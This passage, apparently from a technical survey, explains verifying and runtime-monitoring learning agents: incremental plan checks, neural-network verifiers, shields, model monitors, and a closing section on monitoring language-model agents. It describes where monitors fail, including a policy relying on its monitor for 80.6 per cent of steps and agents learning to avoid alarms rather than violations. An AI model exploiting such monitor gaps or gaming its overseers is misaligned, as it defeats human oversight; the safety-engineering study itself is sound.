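Joint plans grow quickly. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and with 12 joint actions the joint plan is a table of 1,093,500 entries. A typical edit changes one entry in one agent's plan. Gordon's software updates only the joint states that contain the edited state, here 2,025 entries.

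For invariance properties, it then searches the joint plan as follows.

1. It finds the joint states that contain the edited state and that the previous search reached.
2. From each of these, it follows only the changed transition.
3. It reports a violation if the transition's joint action is forbidden.
4. If the transition leads to a state that the previous search had already covered, it stops there. Otherwise it continues from the new state as a full search would.

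In the worst case, this takes as long as a full search, because one new transition can lead to almost the whole joint plan. The method also relies on the old plan having passed, so the learner cannot skip the check after one edit and run it only after the next. It is sound only for properties that have no time order or that concern what happens later. It could miss a violation of "a permit precedes every delivery", because it starts in the middle of the plan, without information about earlier actions.

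Gordon timed the algorithms on a Sun Ultra 10, a workstation from the late 1990s. Each figure below is an average over 30 runs with three randomly generated 45-state plans.

| Edit and property | Full search | Incremental check |
|---|---|---|
| Random change, invariance | 0.212 s | 0.0005 s |
| Random change, response | 0.183 s | 0.091 s |
| Widening, response, by search | 2,870 s | 2,424 s |
| Widening, response, by local test | 2,870 s | 0.000006 s |

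*Times for verification alone, from Gordon.*

The incremental search was about 400 times faster for invariance properties but only twice as fast for response properties. The order of events matters for a response property, so the software has to revisit states it has already covered. After widening edits, the incremental search's speed advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

The last row shows Gordon's half-billion-fold speed-up, which comes from a test that does no searching. When an edit widens a transition, the test compares the added actions with those the transition already allowed. Suppose again that every pick-up needs a later drop-off.

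- If the transition allowed only drop-offs, some sequence may depend on it for its response. The test therefore accepts the edit only if the new actions are also drop-offs.
- If the transition allowed something else, such as driving, every sequence through it already gets its drop-off elsewhere. The test accepts any new action except a pick-up, which would need a drop-off of its own.

The time this test takes does not grow with the number of states. The test is sound but conservative. If the edit widens "drop off" to "drop off or wait", the test rejects it even when the robot always passes another drop-off point later. Half of the test's verdicts on the 45-state plans and a third of those on the 25-state plans were false alarms.

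The half-billion figure also comes from comparing different tasks. The full search listed every violation it found, an average of 12,553 per run, and each one set off a further search. The local test only had to accept or reject the edit. A full search that stopped at the first violation would probably have finished much sooner. Gordon still seems right that an agent can test a long series of edits in microseconds and keep one that passes, in far less time than one full search. Repeated attempts do not weaken the guarantee, because the test never accepts a bad edit.

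### Verifying a neural policy

An update to a neural network usually changes many weights at once, in one or more layers, so there is no small edited part where a search could start. There is also no simple edit that corresponds to deleting a transition, because lowering a weight can raise one output and reduce another.

A neural-network verifier checks whether a network's outputs have a given property for every input in a given range. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 for a negative one. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. If n ReLUs could have inputs of either sign, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. Exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

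Most exact verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem only where necessary. Suppose a tiny policy turns a sensor reading x between −1 and 1 into a motor command

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first bounds each ReLU separately. Each can be as large as 1, so the command could be as large as 2, and the property remains unproved. The verifier then splits the problem. If x is positive or zero, the second ReLU is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both cases pass, which proves the property with three bound calculations.

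Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how well current tools verify larger networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent). It ran on a server with 128 gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of its own, so a small robot would have to send its policy elsewhere for such a check.

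| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | About 30 s |
| Cersyve | Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | About 90 s |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | About 2 min |
| CIFAR100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | About 100 s |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 20 min |

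*Limits calculated from the total time for each benchmark that Ladner and colleagues list.*

Many problems take less time than the limits allow. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, some of the VGGNet16 problems vary only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed.

Most of these problems cover far less than a policy check would. In a typical image problem, the verifier checks whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's answer. A policy check has to cover every situation the agent may meet and how its actions affect the next one. Cersyve comes closest to such a check. Its networks combine the policy with a model of the machine's motion and a learned safety function that marks out a region of states. The verifier has to prove that every state in the region is safe and that the machine cannot leave it. These machines have only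 two to six state variables.

Harder problems can take far longer to check. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Its creator ran 60,000 checks on them with α,β-CROWN, and 2,994 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. Those 2,994 checks alone used nearly 35 days of computing time. For one classifier, 14 per cent of the checks timed out.

A quick, incomplete check can settle some of the easier cases. The competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a violation and then computes bounds without splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, mostly by finding violations. An agent needs a proof before it can release an update, and SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winner.

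Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample, and one did so 955 times. The winner had one such case. An agent that releases updates automatically has no engineer to question a suspicious verdict. One possible remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for tools to output their proofs. A simpler program could then check each proof.

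### Reusing a proof after an update

An update changes the bounds throughout a network, but the splits that helped verify the old version often help with the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool based on this idea, IVAN, which stores the splits from the old proof as a tree and starts verifying the new network from the tree's leaves.

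In the motor example, suppose an update changes the policy to y = 1.2 × ReLU(x) + 0.9 × ReLU(−x). A verifier that starts from scratch would again bound the whole problem, fail, and split it. IVAN would start with the two cases, so it would calculate two bounds instead of three. These are 1.2 and 0.9, both below 1.5. IVAN still has to check the bounds because the old verdict may no longer hold. If the first weight rises to 1.6, the bound for that case becomes 1.6 and the property is false, because the command reaches 1.6 when x = 1.

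IVAN also removes splits that achieved little in the old proof. In an example by Ugare and colleagues, verifying the updated version of a four-ReLU network took nine bound calculations from scratch, five when starting from the old tree, and three when starting from that tree with one ineffective split removed.

On larger networks, the savings were useful but modest. IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The largest speed-up on a single problem was 43-fold.

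Reuse can fail, or save little, for several reasons.

- **The architecture changes.** The stored tree refers to particular ReLUs, so IVAN cannot apply it to a network with a different structure.
- **The weights change too much.** Ugare and colleagues prove that the old splits are certain to be enough only if the change stays below a calculated bound. In the motor example, they are enough as long as neither weight exceeds 1.5. Beyond the bound, IVAN may have to split the cases further, and if the old splits no longer help, they only add work.
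- **The property changes.** IVAN uses the proof of the same property on the old network, so a new requirement needs a first proof of its own.
- **The old proof never finished.** If the last check timed out, there is no complete tree to start from.

A check like Cersyve's is also difficult to repeat after the policy changes, because its safety function was trained for the old policy. The new policy may be safe but not fit that function. The agent would then have to train another safety function before the verifier could prove the new policy safe.

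Ugare and colleagues' tests include networks whose weights had been rounded to save memory. A single step of reinforcement learning may change the weights less than rounding does, but the changes accumulate. If the verifier checks only every hundredth version, it has to reuse a stored proof from a hundred steps earlier.

### When updates arrive faster than proofs

One verifier can check every update only if each verification takes no longer than the interval between updates. Suppose an agent updates its policy every 10 seconds and verifying a version takes 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes is plausible, since eight checks that each used the average ACAS Xu time limit would take about that long. The learner produces 90 versions during each verification, so if the verifier always starts with the newest version, the agent can release one update in 90.

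The released policy is also out of date. It is 15 minutes old when its proof is finished, and the agent uses it until the next proof is ready, when it is 30 minutes old. If the next version fails verification, the agent has to keep the old one for another 15 minutes.

The table shows what the speed-ups that Ugare and colleagues measured would achieve here.

| Speed-up from reuse | Verification time | Updates released | Age of policy in use |
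|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | 1 in 90 | 15–30 min |
| 2.4 times | 6 min 15 s | 1 in 38 | 6–13 min |
| 3.8 times | 3 min 57 s | 1 in 24 | 4–8 min |
| 43 times | 21 s | 1 in 2 | 20–50 s |

Even the largest speed-up falls short of the 90-fold speed-up needed to release every update. It was also the best result for a single problem, while a policy check consists of many problems, and the slowest one determines how long the check takes.

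Additional computers can verify more updates or verify each one sooner. With 90 verifiers starting 10 seconds apart, the agent could release every update, but each would still arrive 15 minutes late. To shorten the delay, the computers have to split the work of verifying a single version. Branch and bound allows this because the cases are independent, but some cases take much longer than others, so 90 computers would not make verification 90 times faster.

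The delay also affects learning, because the agent collects its experience with a policy 90 to 180 updates behind the one it is training. Some training methods can learn from the actions of an older policy, but on-policy methods, which are common in robotics, assume that the data comes from the current policy or one very close to it.

Verifying a neural policy is therefore generally too slow for an agent that updates every few seconds, but fast enough for one that updates overnight or for a plan as small as Gordon's. Between these cases, whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly the world changes. A policy that is 30 minutes old is good enough for a robot adjusting to worn tyres, but not for one that has just driven onto ice.

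### Checking actions instead of the policy

The main way to avoid this problem is to verify each action rather than the policy. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the safety proof for an action check remains valid after every update to the policy, so the learner can change all its weights every 10 seconds and release each version immediately.

Checking each command also takes much less time than verifying the policy again. Jäger and colleagues' check took 0.028 milliseconds on average. At 20 commands a second, that is 5.6 milliseconds of checking in the 10 seconds between updates, compared with 15 minutes to verify the policy. Updating the learned policy also doesn't require repeating the offline calculations behind their check or behind a shield's table of risks.

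The proof is independent of the policy only if the update changes nothing else in the system. Some agents use one neural network both to choose actions and to estimate where obstacles are. If the monitor relies on those estimates, each update also changes the monitor's input. The estimates then need their own check, or the monitor needs a separate source of information.

Test results depend more on the policy than proofs do. A new policy may take the robot to places where the model is less accurate or the check takes longer. Jäger and colleagues found by driving their robot that it needed a 15-step prediction, and a policy that drives differently might need a longer one.

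The more basic limitation is that an action check enforces only the safety property in its model. If the model covers only collisions, an update could make a warehouse robot drive in circles in an empty corner, and every command would pass because none brings the robot near a shelf or a person. The robot would no longer deliver anything. The check would also allow it to park in front of a fire exit.

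Gordon similarly argues that an engineer could block a forbidden action at runtime instead of verifying the plan, but would then have no assurance that the plan still works well without that action. Blocking is clearly not enough for a response property, such as requiring a robot to drive to its dock when its battery is low. A monitor can stop the robot from taking new tasks, but it cannot make the robot drive to the dock by blocking commands. A backup controller could do that, but someone would have to verify that it gets the robot there.

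An agent can combine the two kinds of check. The action check runs at every step, so the agent can try a new version of the policy immediately. A slower check of the whole policy looks for cases where the agent would fail to finish a task. If it finds one, the agent returns to the last version that passed. In the example above, a useless policy could stay in use for up to half an hour, but the action check would enforce the safety property throughout. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of half an hour of poor work.

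### Training with a monitor in place

If the monitor stays on while the agent learns, the agent adapts to it. The monitor can help by preventing disasters that would end training early, but the agent may also learn a policy that works only because the monitor keeps correcting it.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides evidence for both effects. Its controllers choose a command and how long to wait before the next one, because longer waits reduce communication. A monitor overrides unsafe choices, and the learner receives a penalty for them. When the researchers removed both the override and the penalty, the controllers had to act more often. The average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor drone. One measure of position error also doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone.

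The monitor therefore helped, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the override from the effect of the penalty. The intervals come from the best saved version of each controller, so a typical version may have gained more or less.

Another test in the same paper shows how heavily a learned policy can rely on its monitor. The researchers fixed the interval and let the learner choose only the command. With the pendulum, the monitor intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved much like its backup, a standard linear controller that acted at the shortest interval. Someone watching only the pendulum would have seen it balance and might have credited the learned policy.

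Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between training runs, so a fair test of a monitor needs many runs. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) trained 880 agents, using ten different random seeds for each combination of methods, and averaged the results. Engineers can measure how much a finished policy relies on the monitor by running it in a simulator with the monitor switched off and counting the violations.

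The learner's reliance on the monitor depends partly on how it records an overridden action. Suppose a robot at a junction can take a shortcut through a closed area or a detour that earns a reward of 2. Whenever the robot proposes the shortcut, the monitor sends it on the detour. The learner can record the override in several ways.

| What the learner records | Value of short cut | Value of detour | Likely result |
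|---|---|---|---|
| The short cut earned 2 | 2 | 2 | The robot goes on proposing the short cut |
| The detour earned 2 | Unchanged | 2 | Depends on the initial value of the short cut |
| The detour earned 2, and the short cut earned 2 minus a penalty of 1 | 1 | 2 | The robot learns to choose the detour |

The top row shows the mistake that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against. The text recommends recording only the executed action, which avoids the mistake but gives the learner no information about the short cut. If the learner starts with an estimate of 5 for the short cut, perhaps because short cuts elsewhere were quick and legal, nothing lowers that estimate and the robot may propose the short cut every time.

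A penalty corrects this, but the agent may again learn to avoid alarms instead of violations. A large penalty may also make the agent stay further from the limit than necessary. On-policy training methods adjust the probability of the action the policy chose, so they cannot simply treat the monitor's replacement action as the policy's own choice.

A mask avoids the question of which action to credit because the agent chooses only among permitted actions and executes the one it chooses. But the policy never learns about the actions forbidden in a state, so it may choose them as readily as any others if someone later switches the mask off.

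If the monitor always stays on and its model is right, a policy that relies on it is still safe. In practice, a policy that relies on the monitor issues more unsafe commands, so an imperfect monitor misses more of them. Suppose a monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000, and the robot issues 72,000 commands an hour. If 0.1 per cent of the policy's commands are unsafe, one unsafe command gets through about every 14 hours. If 80.6 per cent are unsafe, as with the pendulum, 58 get through every hour. Each update can change that percentage, so engineers should count interventions for every new version, even if the safety proof has not changed.

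## When the model is wrong or has to be updated

Counting interventions shows how heavily a policy relies on its monitor, but not whether the monitor's model is right. Jäger and colleagues' one-step check, for example, worked in simulation but failed on the real robot. A monitor can look for such a mismatch while the agent runs by comparing its prediction for each control period with the measurement that follows.

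### Comparing each transition with the model

The ModelPlex method turns a verified model into monitors and a proof that they are correct. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add such monitors to a reinforcement-learning agent. In their simplest example, a car on a straight road can either accelerate at a fixed rate A or coast. Before the car drives, an engineer uses a theorem prover to show that a safety property holds whichever option the car chooses each time and however long it keeps to that choice. ModelPlex then produces two checks.

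The controller monitor runs before an action takes effect. It passes the action if the chosen acceleration is A or 0. The model monitor runs afterwards and compares the result with the equations of motion. If the car accelerated for t seconds from speed v and position p, both of these must hold:

new speed = v + At

new position = p + vt + At²/2

If the car coasted, its speed must still be v and its new position must be p + vt. Any other result means the car did something the proof does not cover.

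A car travelling at 10 metres per second and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared should reach 10.1 metres per second after one 50-millisecond control period. If the wheels spin on ice and the car reaches only 10.02 metres per second, that speed fits neither accelerating nor coasting, so the monitor reports a mismatch. The check needs only a few arithmetic operations, so even a microcontroller could run it in every control period.

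Exact equality is too strict for a real car, whose engine and sensors are never perfect. Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent can observe its whole state directly. An engineer who wants a tolerance should build it into the model before the proof, for example by allowing any acceleration between 1.8 and 2.2. Loosening only the monitor will let through transitions that the proof does not cover.

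Sensor errors also delay detection. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.2. The car on ice falls behind the prediction by 0.08 metres per second in each period, so it takes three periods for the gap to exceed what sensor error could explain.

### What the agent may do after a mismatch

Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control restricts the agent to the verified actions only while the model fits.

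1. The model monitor compares the last transition with the model.
2. If the transition fits, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor passes.
3. If it does not fit, the agent may choose any action it has.
4. The agent executes the action and learns from the result.

As long as every transition fits the model, the safety property holds throughout training and for the finished policy. As with other action checks, the proof does not depend on how the agent learns.

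After a mismatch, the method guarantees nothing about safety. The argument for lifting the limits is that they came from a model that has just proved wrong, so the list of safe actions may be wrong too. For example, a verified cruise controller might allow only accelerating, coasting and braking when the car needs to steer to avoid a lorry skidding across the road. But a learner with no experience of skidding lorries can't be relied on to steer the right way. For most robots, switching to a backup controller that slows down or stops seems a better first response than experimenting, even though the backup's safety proof may no longer hold either.

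When the agent experiments outside the model, Fulton and Platzer have it set efficiency aside and learn to return to situations the model describes. They convert the monitor's yes-or-no condition into a number that measures how far a transition is from fitting the model, and use that number as a reward. In a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, this reduced the number of unsafe states the agent entered outside the model, though they call their experiments preliminary.

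Two further gaps remain even if the agent does return. First, the model monitor checks a transition only after it has happened, so if the car skids into a wall, the monitor detects the mismatch only once the car has crashed. Second, a single transition that fits the model is enough to restore the verified limits, although the theorem requires every transition to have fitted. After a skid, the car may be so close to the vehicle ahead that the verified actions can no longer prevent a collision. The guarantee applies again only if the car has reached a state that meets the original proof's starting conditions. Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes a later approach that learns with several models instead of one.

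### Checking assumptions about the surroundings

Models also contain assumptions about people and other machines, which equations of motion don't capture. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) studied a cruise-control program that acts on four beliefs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. If the model assumes nothing about these beliefs, the model checker must try all 16 combinations after every action. With such a model, it explored 4,906 states in about half an hour.

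The researchers then added two assumptions: the driver never presses both pedals at once, and accelerates only when it is safe. These rule out six of the 16 combinations, and verification then involved 1,677 states and took 8 minutes 22 seconds. This reduction is useful only if drivers behave as assumed, so the software generates a runtime monitor from the same description that produced the model. The monitor reports any event that the assumptions exclude.

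The assumptions can hide unsafe behavior, as in a second version of the program that lets the driver accelerate at any time. The property "whenever the car stops being safe, it eventually brakes or becomes safe again" fails without the assumptions, because a driver could keep accelerating into danger, but the model checker proves it when they are included. In the simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could still crash the car, and the monitor logged an error when the driver accelerated.

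The error message did not prevent the crash. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and verify the program again, while in a deployed car, the software should hand control to a person or a failsafe system. They also point out that a broken assumption need not be dangerous, since a driver may touch both pedals without harm. A car that handed over control every time would soon annoy its driver, but the researchers left separating harmless violations from serious ones to later work.

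The monitor is also limited to the program's information about its surroundings. If the sensors wrongly indicate that it is safe to accelerate, the monitor receives a permitted event and raises no alarm.

### Shields that allow for a range of probabilities

A single transition can disprove an equation of motion, but it can rarely disprove a Markov model. On the icy grid described earlier, the robot slides with probability 0.1. One slide is consistent with that model, but also with a model where the probability is 0.3. A shield can allow for this uncertainty by giving each transition probability a range and calculating with the worst value in it.

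For the robot in cell U1, the three-step risk of heading north is p² × (2 − p), where p is the slip probability. This gives a risk of 0.019 for p = 0.1. The table assumes that p is the same in every cell, that the robot slid in exactly 10 per cent of the observed moves, and that the shield's threshold is 0.05.

| Observed moves | 95% interval for p | Worst-case risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049–0.176 | 0.057 | Block |
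| 1,000 | 0.082–0.120 | 0.027 | Permit |
| 10,000 | 0.094–0.106 | 0.021 | Permit |

After 100 moves, the shield blocks every action in U1, because heading east carries the same worst-case risk and heading south carries a higher one. The ice is the same in every row, so the shield becomes more permissive only because it has more data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals of this kind, but their shield limits the risk of a whole run instead of each action. The agent has a budget, which is the probability of failure it is still allowed. With each action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets must not exceed the current one.

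This solves the coin-toss problem from the discussion of precomputed shields, in which a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms and the agent may fail in at most half of its runs. Before the toss, it can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. If the coin's bias is uncertain and the probability of entering the left room could be as high as 0.55, the agent could fail in 55 per cent of its runs, which breaks the limit. It must then lower the left room's budget to 0.91, so it may take the fatal action there at most 91 per cent of the time.

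If every true probability lies within its interval, any policy the shield permits meets the safety limit, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. The researchers tested their shields in three simulated tasks, with the overall confidence set to 95 per cent and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. These shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields that used only the most likely value of each probability, without an interval, often fell below that level with small and moderate samples, though they frequently earned good rewards. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, so the main evidence for the method is the proof.

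The robust shields achieved this safety but led to lower rewards when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

An interval can't rule out an event that has never occurred. If a wheel has not locked in 10,000 moves, the chance that it locks on a given move is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it could still be 1 in 100,000. At 20 moves a second, that would be one locked wheel about every 83 minutes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle this by assuming either that the engineer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. The samples alone can't prove either assumption.

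### Shields that allow for perception errors

A shield with perfect probabilities still fails if it looks up the wrong state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the perception network's single answer with a set of possible states. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that determines the size of such sets from labelled examples. In a simple version, an engineer runs the network on images whose true states are known and finds a cut-off score that the true state reaches in 95 per cent of cases. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score reaches the cut-off.

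The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set. On the icy grid, a blurred image might leave both U1 and L1 possible. With a threshold of 0.15, the shield allows all three moves in U1 and only north in L1, so the robot may go north. With a threshold of 0.05, it allows no moves in L1, so the robot is stuck even if it is really in U1. Scarbro and colleagues' shield has no fallback rule for this case, but they suggest the agent might take another reading, halt or alert an operator.

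Their proof applies only to an agent with perfect perception that starts safe and never gets stuck. For such an agent, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the threshold for each action. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96 per cent, so it is of little use unless λ is very small.

For an agent with imperfect perception, the researchers would like to guarantee that each permitted action is acceptably safe with probability 0.95. They could not prove this, because the 95 per cent applies to images like those used for calibration. Those images came from a robot placed at random positions, whereas a shielded robot visits some positions far more often than others. If the perception network is least accurate at the positions the shielded robot visits most, the set of states it predicts will omit the true state more than 5 per cent of the time. The researchers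 propose recalibrating on new images from the shielded robot, but left this to later work. An agent that keeps training its perception network would also have to recalibrate after each update.

The test used a simulated wheeled robot to represent an aircraft following a taxiway's centre line. The network classified each camera image into one of 15 states, which combined five positions with three headings. The researchers built a Markov model from the network's error rates and calculated the results for runs of up to 30 steps.

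Scarbro and colleagues found that the conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used only the network's single answer. With 95 per cent coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and in some settings also completed more runs. With 99 or 99.5 per cent coverage, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than without the method. Failures fell partly because some runs ended early. The Markov model treats perception errors as independent, so it does not represent sun glare that causes errors for several seconds.

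Checking the set takes little time, since the shield only has to look up each state and keep the actions common to all of them. Storing an answer for every possible set would take far more memory, because fifteen states have 32,768 subsets and each additional state doubles the number. Scarbro and colleagues therefore recommend computing the answers during operation for the sets that occur.

### Learning the model without taking too many risks

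Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample every action in every state because they had a simulator. A real robot would have to drive towards the lava thousands of times to measure how often it slides in. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead build the model from the agent's own experience. They assume engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely each is.

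The agent begins with no data, so its shield classifies almost every action as unsafe and usually allows only the least risky ones. While the agent learns its task, the software counts the outcomes of each action. Every 1,000 episodes, it recalculates the intervals and computes a new shield with the model checker PRISM.

This loop can get stuck because the shield blocks untried actions as well as those that have often led to disaster, so the agent never collects the data that would show an untried action to be safe. In experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent eventually stopped trying other routes once the shield had accepted one, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes.

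An optimistic shield avoids the problem by using the best value in each interval. If the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the optimistic shield permits the action while a robust shield blocks it. The agent can then learn whether the risk is above the limit, but it may have an accident in the process.

The researchers address this by keeping the robust shield but letting the agent ignore it occasionally. With probability 0.05 at each step, the agent picks at random from all its actions, including the blocked ones. That is about five random choices in a 100-step episode, so no guarantee can hold during training. The researchers aim instead for a small number of violations. In most of the environments, there were about as many violations with the adaptive shield as with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

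Their clearest example of the trade-off is a task in which the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned, intervals with a statistical guarantee | −2.56 | 0% |
| Learned, intervals without a guarantee | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

*Average results of the final policies over 100 training runs, from Brorholt and colleagues.*

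The intervals in the second row contain all the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, but they need so much data that the agent achieved almost nothing. The researchers' default method, in the third row, narrows its intervals faster but does not provide that guarantee.

Pessimism about the unknown can even make an agent less safe. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent first found a mediocre route and flew it often. The intervals for that route narrowed, so it looked safer than unexplored alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes.

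More frequent updates did not reliably help either. In the gravity task, recomputing the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 8.2 per cent to zero, but it also lowered the reward from 12.92 to −2.32. In a task where the agent walks round a predator, the shorter interval lowered the reward and increased the share of unsafe episodes. The shield changes so much, particularly at the first update, that the agent has to relearn how to act within it.

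### Growing a safe set on one dataset and certifying it on another

Software that relies on a learned model can approve an unsafe region if it uses the same data to choose the region and to check it. Among many candidate regions, some will look safe only because the sample happened to contain few accidents there, and a search for the largest region that passes will tend to pick one of these. Similarly, an agent that keeps proposing actions will tend to find an unsafe one that a faulty check approves.

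Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using two separate datasets in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. They look for a set of states in which the agent can always act to stay in the set with high probability for a given number of steps.

In the growing phase, the software starts with every state that breaks no rule. It uses the first dataset to cautiously estimate the chance of staying inside, removes the states where that estimate is too low, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. In the certification phase, it tests the resulting set once on the second dataset. The shield adopts the set only if every state passes, and it also takes its list of permitted actions from the second dataset. A set that passes has the required property with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent.

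The second dataset must come from a procedure that was fixed in advance and does not depend on anything the agent has learned. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the guarantee no longer follows directly if the current policy or shield influences data collection. Each later update also needs a fresh batch. This makes certification awkward on a real robot, because the newest shield cannot protect the robot while it gathers the data. The method also requires an initial safe set established by other means.

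The researchers tested the shield on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. They trained each of two learning algorithms 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it.

| Algorithm | Runs with no violation, without shield | With shield | Runs that reached the goal, without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (neural network) | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
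| SARSA (linear) | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The SARSA agent probably reached the goal less often because the climb requires speed, and the shield blocks some fast movements near the edge of the safe set. The results provide little evidence about the probabilistic guarantee, because the simulated car's motion contains no randomness and the researchers tuned the safety margin by hand instead of taking it from the theory.

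### The time it takes to update a model

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how much data a monitor needs. To estimate one probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to have

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent observations. For δ = 0.05, a robot that makes 20 observations a second would need the following times.

| Precision | Observations | Time at 20 per second |
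|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 184 | 9 seconds |
| ±0.05 | 738 | 37 seconds |
| ±0.01 | About 18,450 | 15 minutes |
| ±0.001 | About 1.84 million | 26 hours |

Each line covers a single action in a single state and assumes the robot does nothing else during that time. Estimating 1,000 combinations of state and action to a precision of 0.01 takes more than ten days. For 95 per cent confidence that all 1,000 estimates are within that precision, each one needs about 53,000 observations, which raises the total to a month. The same arithmetic applies to monitors that learn a Markov chain from the logs of language-model agents.

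Tighter intervals and shared data can reduce these figures. Hoeffding's inequality covers every probability, including 0.5, which is the hardest to estimate. For a probability near 0.1, the intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use reach a precision of 0.01 with fewer than 4,000 observations, or little more than three minutes. Sharing data between states reduces the figures much further. If ice is equally slippery in every cell, each move anywhere on the grid improves the same estimate. Hashimoto and colleagues share data more generally by describing all states and actions with 108 numerical features, but their guarantee depends on those features being adequate.

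The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but consecutive observations may contain less information than independent ones. For example, a robot that spends ten seconds on one icy patch records 200 moves, all affected by the same ice.

The problem is harder when the environment changes, because old data become misleading. Suppose the monitor estimates the slip probability on the grid from the last 18,450 moves, which cover 15 minutes. The temperature drops and the true probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.2. The risk of heading north from U1 rises at once from 0.019 to 0.072, above the threshold of 0.05. But most of the stored moves come from the warmer period, so the estimate rises slowly. Even with a margin of 0.01, the shield keeps permitting the move for about eight and a half minutes. A 37-second window would adapt sooner, but its margin of 0.05 would make the shield much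 more conservative the rest of the time.

Detecting a change takes far less data than measuring it. If the old probability of 0.1 were still correct, the robot would slide 20 or more times in 100 moves only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A monitor that counts slides in blocks of 100 moves and raises an alarm at 20 could therefore respond within seconds, but it would also raise a false alarm about every 40 minutes. After an alarm, it can immediately widen its intervals, then narrow them as new observations arrive. A monitor that computes reachable sets can use the wider intervals in the next control period, while a shield that relies on a stored table needs a second, more cautious table computed in advance.

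## Runtime checks on language-model agents

A language-model agent, such as a coding assistant, acts by writing text. The model reads the user's request and the task history, then writes a tool call, which names a program to run and gives its arguments. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A monitor can examine each call before the program runs, much as ROSMonitoring examines a request before it reaches the gripper.

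The monitor cannot compute a reachable set for a language-model agent, because no equation of motion predicts the result of an email or a shell command. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, considers it computationally infeasible to exhaustively verify a policy network as large as a language model. According to *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a monitor can observe only the model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities.

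The agent also changes without any update to its weights. Each tool result alters its context, the text it works from. It may save notes that affect later tasks, and its operator may give it new tools. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can comply with data-protection law in one conversation and break it in the next, with identical code, prompt and weights.

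### Hand-written rules

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) connected it to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, by intercepting the function that runs each step of the agent's loop.

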